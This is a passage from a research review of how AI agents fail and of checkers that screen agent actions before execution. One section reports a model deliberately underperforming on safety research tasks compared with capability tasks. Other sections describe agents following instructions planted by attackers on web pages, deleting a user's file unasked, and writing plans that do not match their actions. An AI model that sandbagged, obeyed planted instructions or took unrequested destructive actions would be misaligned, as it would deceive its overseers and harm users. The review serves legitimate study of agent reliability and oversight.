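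In two other studies, people labeled each failure with one main cause. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the phone agent AutoGLM on requests from older adults. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that use the screen with agents that use text commands on the same 440 desktop tasks, and labeled 80 failures of the best agent of each kind.

| Study and setting | Labels per failure | Shares |
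|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, OSWorld (desktop) | Several | Cognitive 82.6%, visual state 73.1%, hidden operation 67.1%, grounding 27.5% |
| Choi and colleagues, WebForge (web) | Several | Grounding 70.0%, hidden operation 8.0% |
| Zhan and colleagues, phone | One | Intent or capability limits 57.1%, planning or tracking progress 33.3%, unavailable apps or accounts 6.4%, visual or action execution 3.2% |
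| Zhou and colleagues, screen | One | Carrying out the workflow 61.3%, finding the right control 38.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues, text commands | One | Missing or faulty commands 93.8% |

These figures do not show that aiming is a serious problem for one agent and a trivial one for another. The OSWorld shares add up to about 250%. The labeling model's instructions were to divide by all tasks, including the successful ones, and the agent succeeded on 18.3%. If the model followed them, the average failed task had about three of the four labels, and practically every failed task had a cognitive failure, so that label doesn't help much in deciding what to fix. The 82.6% share for cognitive failures is slightly more than the share of tasks that failed, perhaps because of partial credit.

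When each failure gets only one label, later errors aren't counted. If AutoGLM misunderstands a request and then taps the wrong button, Zhan and colleagues can record only one of the two errors as the main cause. They attributed only 2 of the 63 failures to visual or action execution, but more runs may have included a wrong tap.

The categories also differ. The 57.1% for intent or capability limits includes both indirect requests that the agent misread and searches for functions that the app did not offer. Zhou and colleagues have no separate category for missed clicks, so any that contributed to a failure must be counted in one of the two broader categories. They call their proportions a coarse summary because an agent may fail to find a menu when it doesn't know the workflow, or fail to complete the workflow when it can't find the menu.

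Some of the variation comes from the tasks. Choi and colleagues used the same model and the same four labels on OSWorld and WebForge, but grounding errors affected 27.5% of OSWorld tasks and 70.0% of WebForge tasks. Web pages often have many small targets close together, while desktop programs hide more functions in menus. The WebForge figure comes from only 50 tasks, and the agent completed one of them.

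### Errors that hide other errors

The same study tested whether memory helps by adding full screenshots from similar earlier tasks to the agent's input, then trying small crops of those screenshots. The complete system also narrowed the search for relevant memories and supplied examples of recovering from mistakes.

| OSWorld | No memory | Full screenshots | Crops | Complete system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
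| Tasks completed | 18.3% | 20.4% | 25.8% | 27.2% |
| Cognitive failure | 82.6% | 75.0% | 72.4% | 67.1% |
| Visual state misunderstanding | 73.1% | 69.6% | 68.3% | 32.3% |
| Hidden operation blindness | 67.1% | 78.8% | 60.3% | 52.5% |
| Grounding error | 27.5% | 36.1% | 32.1% | 22.5% |

Full screenshots reduced errors about the goal and the state of the screen, but increased hidden operation blindness and grounding errors. Choi and colleagues attribute the increases to the many details in a full screenshot that are irrelevant to the next action.

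The labeling rule suggests another explanation for the grounding errors. A failure counts as a grounding error only if the agent chose the right target but missed it, so choosing the wrong menu doesn't count. In the slide example, the agent with full screenshots got closer to completing the task than the agent without memory, but only the first agent's failure counts as a grounding error. Memory could therefore raise the share of grounding errors without making the agent's aim worse.

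The results with crops give some support to both explanations. Hidden operation blindness fell below its level without memory, as expected if clutter had caused the increase. Grounding errors fell to 32.1%, still above the 27.5% without memory. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to give every agent the same correct target and compare only the clicks.

### Repairing one layer at a time

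Zhou and colleagues tested their own labels by repairing one part of the system and rerunning the tasks. Their command-line agent could change a document only through a set of prepared commands for each program, called skills. The original skills could produce only 37.6% of the results that the grading software checked for. After the researchers had an AI agent repair the skills until every check could pass, the success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%.

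This is a large gain, but much less than the labels implied. They attributed 93.8% of failures to the skills. If each of those failures had needed nothing except a better skill, success would have reached about

48.2% + 0.938 × 51.8% ≈ 97%.

The repairs achieved less than half of that improvement. Even with a working command for everything the grader checked, the agent still had to choose the right commands and combine them correctly. Success on spreadsheet tasks fell from 47.2% to 41.7%. The repairs also used the grading checks, so ordinary developers could expect a smaller gain on new tasks.

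For screen agents, the most common label was failure to carry out the workflow, which the researchers describe as an inability to work out the right sequence of steps. They therefore added the steps to the task instructions. For example, one original task was to create three named tracks in the audio editor Audacity. The expanded version adds the menu path for creating a track, two ways to rename it and the shortcut for saving the project.

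On 176 tasks, these instructions raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task. Average time fell by about a fifth, so the instructions saved the agent some searching. But if not knowing the steps had caused most of the failures, many more tasks should have succeeded. The agent still had to find each control, keep track of its progress and finish a long series of actions.

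Substitution at the request layer had a much larger effect on phone agents. Zhan and colleagues collected requests in interviews with 28 people in China aged 59 to 84. Some described a problem instead of an action, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." For 100 of these requests, the researchers tested concise versions that named the action, keeping the phone and the task the same.

AutoGLM completed 37 tasks with the original wording and 61 with the rewritten wording. Another model, Qwen3-VL-Flash, went from 23 to 46. The 95% interval for AutoGLM's gain is 14 to 34 percentage points. Removing ambiguity can't explain all of that gain, because AutoGLM also improved from 5 to 9 successes on the 18 requests that were already clear. The rewritten requests may have suggested how to do the task, or the agent may have had better luck on the second attempt.

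A planning experiment shows the same pattern of errors moving from one layer to another. *ONTOPLAN* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for household robots in which a language model interprets the request and states the goal formally. A conventional planning program then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. When the language model wrote the action sequence itself, success on 150 simulated tasks fell from 89% to 31%.

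The conventional version also divides tasks into subgoals and revises plans that fail, so the planning program alone may not explain the whole difference. This version returned 149 plans, and the simulated robot could execute all of them. Most of the remaining failures came from linking a phrase in the request to the wrong object or place. Such errors can also occur with a bad planner, but they are harder to notice when the plan would have failed anyway.

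### Failures by screen

A developer may want to know where an agent fails before asking why. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) groups screens into states by what they allow the user to do. Two product pages that look different but serve the same purpose count as one state, while a page for entering directions and a page showing the route count as two. It then calculates how often an agent chooses the right action in each state and on each transition between states.

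Across eight agents, three phone apps and three websites, 20% of the states accounted for 60.4% of the failures (95% interval 36.1% to 76.2%). Part of this concentration reflects how often agents visit each state. In the three cases with reported visit counts, the busiest quarter of states accounted for about 52% of the steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the difficult states were useful targets for repair by having a model suggest a subgoal when an agent reached such a state. The agents' overall rate of correct steps rose by 2.8 percentage points. It fell by 3.2 points when the model gave suggestions in every state, so the extra advice did harm where the agents were already doing well.

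The 2.8-point gain came from runs that the researchers had also used to identify the difficult states. On runs they had set aside, the average gain was 1.88 points. Of 36 combinations of agent and app or website, 17 improved, 16 stayed the same and 3 got worse.

An agent may fail on a route-planning page because the request is vague, because it misreads the page or because it misses a button, so knowing which screen is difficult doesn't identify the faulty layer. The suggestions contain a subgoal but no coordinates, yet they improved performance, which suggests that at least some of the failures came from choosing the wrong action rather than clicking in the wrong place.

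### Damaging one layer on purpose

*Alpha* (Joy, 2026) compares two planners for a simulated robot arm that has to pick up a red block and place it in a marked area. One is the language model Llama 3, which writes its plan as structured text. The other is a script that calculates the steps directly from the block's position. Joy ran the planners in 75 matched pairs, and both runs in a pair had the same starting position, random seed and injected fault.

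| Injected fault | Pairs | Script succeeded | Llama 3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Outdated block position | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Slipping grip | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Target moved out of reach | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Outdated position and slipping grip | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted plan text | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| All | 75 | 48 (64%) | 33 (44%) |

The script's overall advantage comes entirely from the corrupted plans. In the other 60 pairs, each planner succeeded in the same 33 (55%).

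The script never writes its plan as text, so the corruption could not affect it. The 20-point gap therefore shows that only the Llama 3 planner had a vulnerable connection, not that the script handled the same fault better. The software was also designed to reject a corrupted plan and end the run without moving the arm, instead of asking Llama 3 for another plan. Gupta and colleagues' software did ask again after a garbled tool call.

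The size of the fault is also uncertain. By the paper's formula, the lowest setting should corrupt about 46% of plans, yet all five runs at that setting failed. At that rate, this would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so the actual fault may have been stronger than intended.

Joy concludes from the 60 identical pairs of results that the language model had no reasoning deficit under physical faults, but the test was too easy to show this. Both planners always succeeded in 25 of the pairs and always failed in 15. In the other 20, the shared random seed determined whether the block slipped. The planners behaved differently in some runs that both failed. With a medium shift of the target, the script left the block about 22 centimeters from the right place, and Llama 3 left it about 32 away.

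An error in one layer doesn't always cause a failure. The arm received an outdated position, 2.5 centimeters from the block's real one, but its gripper opened 8 centimeters wide and still caught the block. With a smaller gripper, the same error might have caused a failure.

### Blaming the model or the harness

Researchers can also swap an agent's entire model or harness without having a perfect version of either. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined four models with four harnesses and ran them on six benchmarks. Including additional reference systems and tests, they collected 52,168 runs. The table shows average success for two of the models and two of the harnesses on SWE-bench-45, a set of 45 software repair tasks.

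| | Codex CLI harness | OpenCode harness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1% | 32.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% |

Moving from Codex CLI to OpenCode lowers DeepSeek's score by 3.9 points and raises MiniMax's by 32.2. DeepSeek scores higher than MiniMax with Codex CLI but lower with OpenCode. The harness's effect depends on the model, so it makes no sense to attribute a fixed percentage of failures to the harness.

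The effect also depends on the task. On LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long inputs, MiniMax scored 87.0% with Codex CLI and 21.0% with OpenCode. OpenCode has the best average across the three models that ran on all six benchmarks, but that average would be a poor guide for someone using MiniMax on similar tasks.

Zhang and colleagues separately count *valid completions*, runs that end normally and leave a result the benchmark can grade, whether or not it is correct. The following results for the model Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several simulated days, show why this count matters.

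| Harness | Average score (0–100) | Valid completions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 70.36 | 88.0% |
| DeepAgents | 58.65 | 53.3% |
| Codex CLI | 11.96 | 100.0% |
| Pi CLI | 11.93 | 99.3% |

Every run with Codex CLI ended properly, but the agent did very little of the work. Almost half of the runs with DeepAgents ended badly, yet DeepAgents' average score was nearly five times as high. A developer who monitored only crashes and timeouts would choose Codex CLI despite its lower score.

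The researchers searched the records for the cause of the score gap between harnesses. In some runs, Kimi's reasoning included a plan to take an action, but its response contained neither a tool call nor any visible text. This happened in 40.5% of runs with Pi CLI, 6.75% with Codex CLI and none with the other two harnesses, which scored better. The missing actions cannot explain most of the gap, because within both Pi CLI and Codex CLI, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others. The cause of the gap remains unknown.

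### How losses combine

A simple calculation shows why labels and repair experiments can disagree about which layer matters most. Suppose the request matches the person's intent with probability *q* = 0.95. The agent then needs 20 steps. In each step, the plan is right with probability 0.99, the click lands with probability 0.98, and the harness executes and reports it correctly with probability 0.995. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats errors as independent. The chance that one step works is

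*s* = 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995 ≈ 0.965,

and the chance that the whole task succeeds is

*q* *s*²⁰ ≈ 0.47.

Every layer works at least 95% of the time, but the task fails more often than it succeeds.

Agents can correct some mistakes. If the agent notices and repairs an error in a step with probability *r*, the chance of success becomes

*q* [1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)]²⁰.

With *r* = 0.7, this is about 0.77. Recovery within the steps doesn't fix a bad request, because each step can follow the request exactly and still produce the wrong result.

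| Chance of success | No recovery | 70% recovery | 90% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 46.9% | 77.1% | 88.6% |
| With a perfect request | 49.4% | 81.1% | 93.3% |
| With perfect aim | 70.3% | 86.8% | 92.2% |

If an agent can't recover from missed clicks, perfect aim would add about 23 points and a perfect request only 2.5. If it recovers from 90% of them, fixing the request helps more, even though the request and the agent's aim are unchanged. Misunderstood requests should therefore cause a larger share of failures in agents that recover well, even if those agents miss just as often.

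The gains from repairing each layer separately add up to less than the total loss. In the system without recovery, perfecting only the request gains about 2.5 points, only the plan 10, only the aim 23, and only the execution 5. These gains total about 41 points, but the system loses 53. The other 12 points are lost in runs with errors in more than one layer, which no single repair would fix.

Real errors are not independent, because an agent that misses a button may miss it again in the same way, as GTA1 did. The chance of recovery also depends on who notices the error. In *PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a screen agent working alone failed or only partly completed 26 of 38 difficult tasks. The researchers reran those 26 with a person who could edit the remaining plan, give advice or mark the right place on a screenshot.

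The result improved in 23 tasks, 17 of which succeeded completely. People intervened an average of 2.04 times per task. Venkatesan and colleagues take this as evidence that people can often repair failures without restarting the task. They do not report rerunning the tasks without help, so some might have gone better anyway. The people making the corrections were experts, and an ordinary user might not have noticed the errors as quickly.

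### What a lower layer can recover

Information theory sets a limit on what an agent can learn from a request. Let *X* be the person's intent, *Y* the request and *Z* the action. If the action depends on the intent only through the request, the *data-processing inequality* states that

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

Here *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the mutual information between intent and request, which measures in bits how much the request reduces uncertainty about the intent. The model's action cannot contain more information about the intent than the request does, however capable the model is.

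One of the requests in ElderBench is "Add this number to the blacklist." Suppose the person could mean any of eight phone numbers, each equally likely. Identifying the right one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and the request supplies none of them. An agent with only the request has a one in eight chance of blocking the right number.

But a phone agent also has a screenshot. If the person is looking at a single number, the image supplies all three missing bits. With *C* for this context, the limit becomes

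*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*, *C*).

About 13% of ElderBench requests contain references like "this number" that depend on what the person means at that moment. A lower layer can recover a detail the request omitted if that detail reaches the agent another way, such as through the screen. If the screen shows two possible numbers, the agent still lacks one bit of information and has to guess or ask.

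Sometimes an agent's surroundings don't contain the information it needs to interpret an instruction. Nam and colleagues gave their household system ten ambiguous instructions, including one to bring "the book I was reading yesterday" to "my room". The system had a complete record of the objects in the house, but not of who had been reading what. It reached the intended goal in eight of the ten tasks when a person answered its questions, and in one when an automatic reply told it to make reasonable assumptions.

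The inequality limits the information available to the agent, but the agent may not use the information it has. In the fixed-scene robot tests, classifiers could identify the requested object from the policy's internal states while the arm reached for a different one.

### Inability and unwillingness

The calculations above treat a poor result as a limit of ability, but a model may also be able to do better work than it delivers. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI compared how its model GPT-6 Astra performed on matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as research on making models more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version.

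A lack of coding skill should affect both versions about equally, so it does not easily explain the gap. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol performed essentially the same on both, which suggests that the safety tasks were not simply harder. OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but did not establish the exact cause.

Someone labeling only the safety runs could easily have attributed these failures to poor planning or weak programming. A better plan might not have helped, because the model had done better on comparable work without one. To detect this kind of failure, researchers have to compare tasks that are equally difficult but have different purposes.

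## Checking an action before it is carried out

Some software inspects an action after the model has chosen it and before the harness or the robot executes it. This can prevent harm that a later diagnosis can't undo, since knowing which layer failed helps a developer repair the agent but doesn't restore a deleted file. The software can't observe the action's real effect yet, so it has to compare the action, or the plan behind it, with something that already exists.

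| Comparison | Loss it can catch | Loss it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with instruction | A misread request | A sound plan carried out badly |
| Action with plan | A missed click or a wrong grasp | A bad plan carried out well |
| Action with instruction | Both of the above, if the checker understands the action | A condition the person never stated, unless the checker guesses it |
| Action with the model's other attempts | A choice the model is unsure about | An error the model makes every time |

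### The plan against the instruction

A misread request does the least harm if someone catches it before the agent acts. TiCoder does this for programs by asking the user about test cases on which candidate programs give different results. If an agent writes out a plan, a person or a second model can compare it with the instruction.

Checking an agent's plan before it acts helps only if the errors are in the plan. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a robot policy to write a short plan, such as "pick up the soup", before moving. On tasks like those in its training data, the written plans were always correct and most of the failures came from the movements, so reviewing the plans would not have prevented the failures.

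Many agents don't write a plan that others can read, so a checker may have to infer one. A method called InferAct uses a model to infer the agent's task from its actions, then compares that task with the instruction. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) adapted InferAct for computer-use agents and tested it on 2,264 actions, 1,000 of them misaligned. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, it flagged 96.0% of the misaligned actions, but only 48.4% of the actions it flagged were misaligned. Those rates imply that it flagged about 1,980 actions, almost nine in ten of those tested. One likely reason is that a few clicks fit many possible tasks, which makes the inferred task a poor standard for judging an action.

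### The action against the plan

Wu, Li and colleagues' own check starts from the written plan and asks whether a movement would achieve it. In one of their examples, the task is to put the alphabet soup and the butter in a basket. The policy correctly writes that it needs to pick up the soup, then grasps the cream cheese. Their system, SEAL, tries to prevent this as follows:

1. The policy writes the next step of its plan.
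2. It generates ten different sequences of movements for that step.
3. A simulator predicts where each sequence would lead.
4. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, receives the first image of the task, the predicted final image and the written step, and judges whether the step has been achieved.
5. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials on familiar simulated tasks. It also helped with new combinations of those tasks, where using ten candidate sequences instead of one improved success by 15%. Its success rate fell to 45% when the researchers changed the background and camera position, but that was still the highest of the four methods compared.

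These results show what the check can do when its predictions are almost perfect, since they came from copies of the simulator in which the robot then acted. A physical robot would need a learned model or a digital copy of the room, and any difference between that copy and the room would be a model gap. Wu and colleagues did not test the check on a real robot.

The check also doesn't test whether the plan matches the instruction. If the policy's written plan is to get the cream cheese when the person asked for soup, SEAL will select the sequence that best delivers the cream cheese. GPT-4o receives only the first and last images, so it can't detect anything in between that leaves no trace in the last one, such as the arm striking the edge of the table.

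### The action against the instruction

Comparing the action directly with the instruction covers more of the chain, but the checker then needs a definition of a good action. Ning and colleagues call an action *aligned* if it meets three conditions:

- It serves the user's instruction and not some other directive, such as text that an attacker has planted on a web page.
- It does not have unauthorized or undesired consequences.
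- Someone could reasonably interpret it as contributing to the task, directly or indirectly.

An action that fails any of these is misaligned. An aligned action can still be slow, exploratory or unsuccessful, so the agent's search for the transition setting in the wrong Impress menu was not misaligned.

The second condition is the hardest to apply. In one example, a user asks an agent to extract the subtitles from a video and save them in the same folder. The agent does so, checks the subtitle file, then deletes the original video to tidy up. The instruction never mentioned keeping the video, so a checker can flag the deletion only by assuming that people usually want to keep their files. Such a guess about unstated intent can lead the checker to block an action the user wanted or allow one they didn't.

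Ning and colleagues built a benchmark, MisActBench, from 558 recorded runs of screen agents. Three people labeled each of the 2,264 actions and agreed closely (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). They found 1,264 aligned actions and 1,000 misaligned ones. Of the misaligned actions, 562 followed an attacker's planted instructions, 210 caused or risked harm without any attacker, and 228 were merely irrelevant to the task. Harmful mistakes were rare in ordinary runs, so the researchers created many of them by inserting an unwanted subgoal, such as deleting a file, into a normal run and replaying it.

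The labelers had an advantage over any checker because their software showed them the screen after the action as well as before it. A checker has to decide without knowing what the action will do, so some of its errors may be unavoidable at this stage.

### Two stages of checking

DeAction, the researchers' own checker, works in two stages. First, a model limited to one sentence of explanation quickly checks whether the action is an obvious and necessary step, such as opening an email program when the task is to send an email. If the model can't confirm this, a slower analysis looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts the outcome, and then judges whether the action and outcome fit the instruction.

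The checker also needs a record of what has happened so far. DeAction keeps a one-sentence summary of each earlier step, about 41 tokens long, instead of a screenshot, which takes more than 1,000 tokens. The summaries gave better and faster results than screenshots.

Ning and colleagues compared DeAction with InferAct and with Task Shield, which breaks the task and the action into small instructions and compares them in pairs. The table shows results with GPT-5.1 Thinking, the best model for DeAction. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall* is the share of misaligned actions that set off an alarm.

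| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| InferAct | 56.0% | 70.1% |
| Task Shield | 61.3% | 73.6% |
| DeAction | 89.9% | 76.8% |

Attacks are the easiest cases to catch. In a breakdown by type, DeAction caught 89.9% of the actions that followed planted instructions, 73.8% of the harmful mistakes and 67.7% of the irrelevant actions. Its recall on the 438 misaligned actions that involved no attacker works out to about 71%. The breakdown implies an overall recall of 81% rather than 76.8%, so it must come from a different configuration, but the order of difficulty is probably the same.

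Some of DeAction's errors occur because it, like the agent, has to identify which interface element is at a given point on the screen. One user wanted a summary slide in LibreOffice Impress, and the agent clicked at (339, 76), on the Slide menu. DeAction mistook this for the Window menu and flagged a reasonable action. In another case, it approved a click on a toolbar button because it expected a formatting change, but the button opened the Print dialog. DeAction understood the request in both cases but misread the screen.

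### False alarms when errors are rare

The checker's precision of 89.9% means that about nine in ten of its alarms were correct on MisActBench, where 44% of actions are misaligned. In ordinary use most actions are presumably fine, so a larger share of its alarms would be false.

The published rates are enough to work out the effect. DeAction caught 768 of the 1,000 misaligned actions. With a precision of 89.9%, it must also have raised about 86 false alarms over the 1,264 aligned actions, a false-alarm rate of 6.8%. If *p* is the share of actions that are misaligned, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

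precision = *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The next table applies this to 10,000 actions, with *r* = 0.768 and *f* = 0.068.

| Share misaligned | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% (as in MisActBench) | 3,392 | 381 | 1,025 | 90% |
| 10% | 768 | 614 | 232 | 56% |
| 1% | 77 | 676 | 23 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 682 | 2 | 1% |

If 1% of actions are misaligned, nine alarms in ten are false. For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 6.8% to about 0.8%. The models in this test are about a year old, and newer ones may come closer to that rate. But for any checker with a fixed recall and false-alarm rate, a larger share of alarms will be false as agents improve, because there are fewer real errors to find.

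The 1% is an assumption, since Ning and colleagues don't report how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Another of their experiments suggests that the error rates also change outside MisActBench. They ran DeAction live on OSWorld, using the faster model GPT-5.1 Instant. With this model, DeAction's results on MisActBench imply a false-alarm rate of about 25%. On OSWorld it flagged only 15.9% of all steps, so its false-alarm rate there must have been lower. One possible reason is that MisActBench's creators removed uninformative steps, such as waiting, which are easy to approve. Even so, if 1% of the OSWorld steps were misaligned, at least 15 of every 16 alarms were false.

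This did surprisingly little damage.

| Agent on OSWorld | Tasks completed without DeAction | With DeAction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI CUA | 26.0% | 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 39.6% |

The figures without DeAction come from the public leaderboard, not from new runs, so small differences between them and the figures with DeAction are weak evidence of an effect. False alarms do little harm because DeAction doesn't end the task when it flags an action. It sends the agent an explanation and requests another action, up to three times. Across ordinary and attacked tasks, 78% of the flagged steps ended with an action that DeAction accepted. Ning and colleagues count these as corrected, but that count relies on DeAction's own assessments, and in many cases the original action may have been fine.

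The main drawback of checking is the time it takes. Checking took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds in an average step, even though the fast check alone approved 45% of actions. If every alarm went to a person, that person would have to review 753 alarms to find 77 real ones, and would probably start approving the flagged actions without reading them.

### Choosing among a robot's movements

A robot can't wait seven seconds before each movement, and its motor commands are harder to interpret than a click. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller network, CoVer, to score how well a movement fits an instruction.

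CoVer turns the camera image and the instruction into one vector, **f**, and the movement and the robot's most recent actions into another, **a**. It scales both to length 1 and scores the movement by their dot product, *s* = **f** · **a**, which is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction.

Robot datasets contain almost no examples of wrong movements with labels, so CoVer learns by contrast. Training takes a large batch of demonstrations and treats every other movement in the batch as a wrong answer. For demonstration *i*, training tries to reduce

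*L*ᵢ = −log [exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ)],

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the score of instruction and image *i* with movement *j*. Suppose the right movement scores 0.8 and the only two others score 0.2 and 0.1. The fraction in brackets is then 0.49, and training pushes it toward 1 by raising the first score and lowering the others. A second term does the same in the opposite direction, finding the right instruction and image for each movement. The final version used batches of 32,768.

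When a person gives the robot an instruction, a vision-language model looks at the scene and writes several rephrasings. This happens once, before the robot moves. The policy then proposes five action chunks for each of eight phrasings, and CoVer scores all 40 against the person's original words. The system picks the phrasing with the highest average score, then the highest-scoring chunk for that phrasing. It repeats the proposing, scoring and picking for the next chunk.

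Scoring an action against the original instruction matters because a rephrasing can lose information. When rephrasing a request to put a zucchini on a towel, a language model that couldn't see the scene sometimes replaced "zucchini" with "the vegetable", although a carrot was also on the table.

The researchers tested this in SIMPLER with the policy π0 and deliberately awkward instructions. They compared it with the more common remedy of training the policy itself on rephrased instructions.

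| Version of π0 | Familiar scenes | Scenes with new objects and distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| With one random rephrasing | 42.3% | 28.7% |
| Trained further on rephrased instructions | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| With CoVer | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Trained further, with CoVer | 65.5% | 62.0% |

The paper's headline gains over further training, 22 and 13 points, come from combining both methods (bottom row). CoVer alone still beat further training by 13 and 12 points, and training it took about a quarter as much computation. Random rephrasing had no effect on average, so the gain comes from choosing well and not just from different wording.

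In two tasks on a real robot, the success rate was 45 percentage points higher with CoVer than with further training. On a harder simulated benchmark with the stronger policy π0.5, CoVer raised the success rate from 3.8% to 13.1%, mostly because of one task, scrubbing a pan.

CoVer could learn the same shortcut as the policies. Most of the "wrong" movements in a training batch come from other scenes, so the network can often reject them from the image alone, without using the instruction. The direct test of CoVer has the same weakness. CoVer distinguished the demonstrated movement from a randomly chosen one with 76.5% precision and 78.0% recall, but a random movement is easier to reject than a smooth reach for the wrong object. A task with several cans on the table gives better evidence that CoVer uses the instruction. The robot had to pick up a blue Red Bull can but tended to take a red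 Coca-Cola can instead. Success rose from 6% to 51% with CoVer, compared with 29% with further training.

Kwok and colleagues' system always executes the candidate movement with the highest score, however low that score is. If all 40 movements head for the ketchup, the robot takes the ketchup. A minimum score would let it stop and ask instead. The researchers suggest using CoVer as a monitor in this way, since its scores tended to decline during failed attempts, but they did not test this.

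### The click against the model's other clicks

A minimum score is useful only if someone knows how often actions above it are wrong. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) works out this error rate for clicks. It runs the grounding model ten times for the same click, with some randomness, and bases the score on how far the answers scatter. This requires neither a second model nor access to the grounding model's internals.

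It divides the screen into small squares, counts the clicks in each, and joins neighboring busy squares into regions. It then combines three measures of uncertainty: how close the second-best region comes to the best, how evenly the clicks spread over the regions, and how far they are from being concentrated in one. The last of these has the largest weight (0.6, against 0.2 for each of the others) and equals

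1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²,

where *p*ᵢ is region *i*'s share. If seven clicks land on one small icon and three on another, this measure is 1 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.42, and the combined score is about 0.51. An even split between the icons gives about 0.70, and ten clicks in the same place give a score close to zero.

The system executes a click if its uncertainty *u* is at or below a threshold, and otherwise declines or passes the task to a stronger model. To set the threshold, the developer chooses a limit α on the share of executed clicks that may be wrong, and collects a *calibration set* of tasks with known answers. For each possible threshold, the system counts how many calibration clicks it would execute and how many of those miss. Because a small sample can have few misses by chance, the system then calculates an upper bound, the highest true error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the count.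 If 20 of 100 executed clicks miss, the observed rate is 20%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 28%. The system picks the highest threshold whose upper bound is at most α.

The resulting guarantee for the chosen threshold τ is

Pr[ Pr(wrong click | *u* ≤ τ) ≤ α ] ≥ 0.95.

The calibration has at least a 95% chance of producing a threshold that keeps the error rate among executed clicks within the limit.

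The guarantee requires later tasks to resemble the calibration tasks, so it may fail when an agent meets a new program or a different screen resolution. It also covers only the average over all executed clicks, so errors could be concentrated on the few buttons that matter most. The proof covers one threshold fixed in advance, but the procedure tries every threshold and keeps the loosest that passes. The more thresholds it tries, the more likely one is to pass by luck, so the real confidence could be below 95%. In the experiments, though, the average error rate stayed within the limit for each model.

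The limits were very loose. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the strictest limit in the main results allowed 34% of executed clicks to miss, and one model, GTA1-7B, couldn't meet any of the tested limits below 46%. These limits are too loose for an agent that approves payments. They were loose mainly because the models hit only 41% to 52% of the targets on their own. A developer could set a far stricter limit with a more accurate model, such as GPT-6 Astra, provided that model's mistakes also show up as scattered clicks.

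SafeGround was more useful for deciding when to pass a click to another model. Holo1.5-7B scored 52.4% alone, and the larger Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.3%. Together they scored 58.7% when Holo1.5 handled the clicks with low uncertainty and Gemini handled the rest. The two models evidently fail on different targets, and the uncertainty score identifies some of the cases where switching helps.

This kind of check cannot catch an error that the model repeats, as the GTA1 agent did when it kept missing Chrome's list of search engines. Wang and colleagues note that the method is less informative when a model gives nearly the same answer each time. GTA1-7B had the least informative uncertainty of the six models they tested. Its wrong clicks scored as more uncertain than its correct ones only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score also doesn't measure whether the described step is the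 right one. If the person wanted Save but the described step is to click Delete, ten clicks on the center of the Delete button would still show low uncertainty.

### Whether the written plan can be trusted

Reading an agent's plan is the easiest of these checks for a person, and it would be enough if the plan determined the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes written reasoning that is *functional*, meaning it improves performance, from reasoning that is *faithful*, meaning it reflects how the policy chose its action. A policy might not follow its plan even if writing the plan improves its performance.

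Their experiments use policies that drive cars. Given a view of the road, such a policy outputs a description of the scene, a justification, the name of a maneuver and a path. If the policy is faithful, overwriting the maneuver "keep lane" with "turn right" should make the path turn right. This is impractical to test during training, so the researchers check whether neighboring parts of the output agree. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro judge about 20,000 scenes, after confirming on a sample that it matched the majority of four human judges in 87% to 95% of cases.

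| Parts that should agree | Policy trained for an accurate path | Policy also trained for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Description and scene | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Justification and description | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Maneuver and justification | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Path and maneuver | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Path and justification | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| All five | 43.4% | 61.4% |

Someone who reads only the first policy's text will see a maneuver that nearly always follows from the justification, but the path fits that justification only 59.1% of the time. The text is more consistent with itself than with the road or the movement.

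Training for agreement helped but increased path error by about 4%. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the network that rewarded agreement in training had learned from Gemini's judgments, and Gemini also judged the results.

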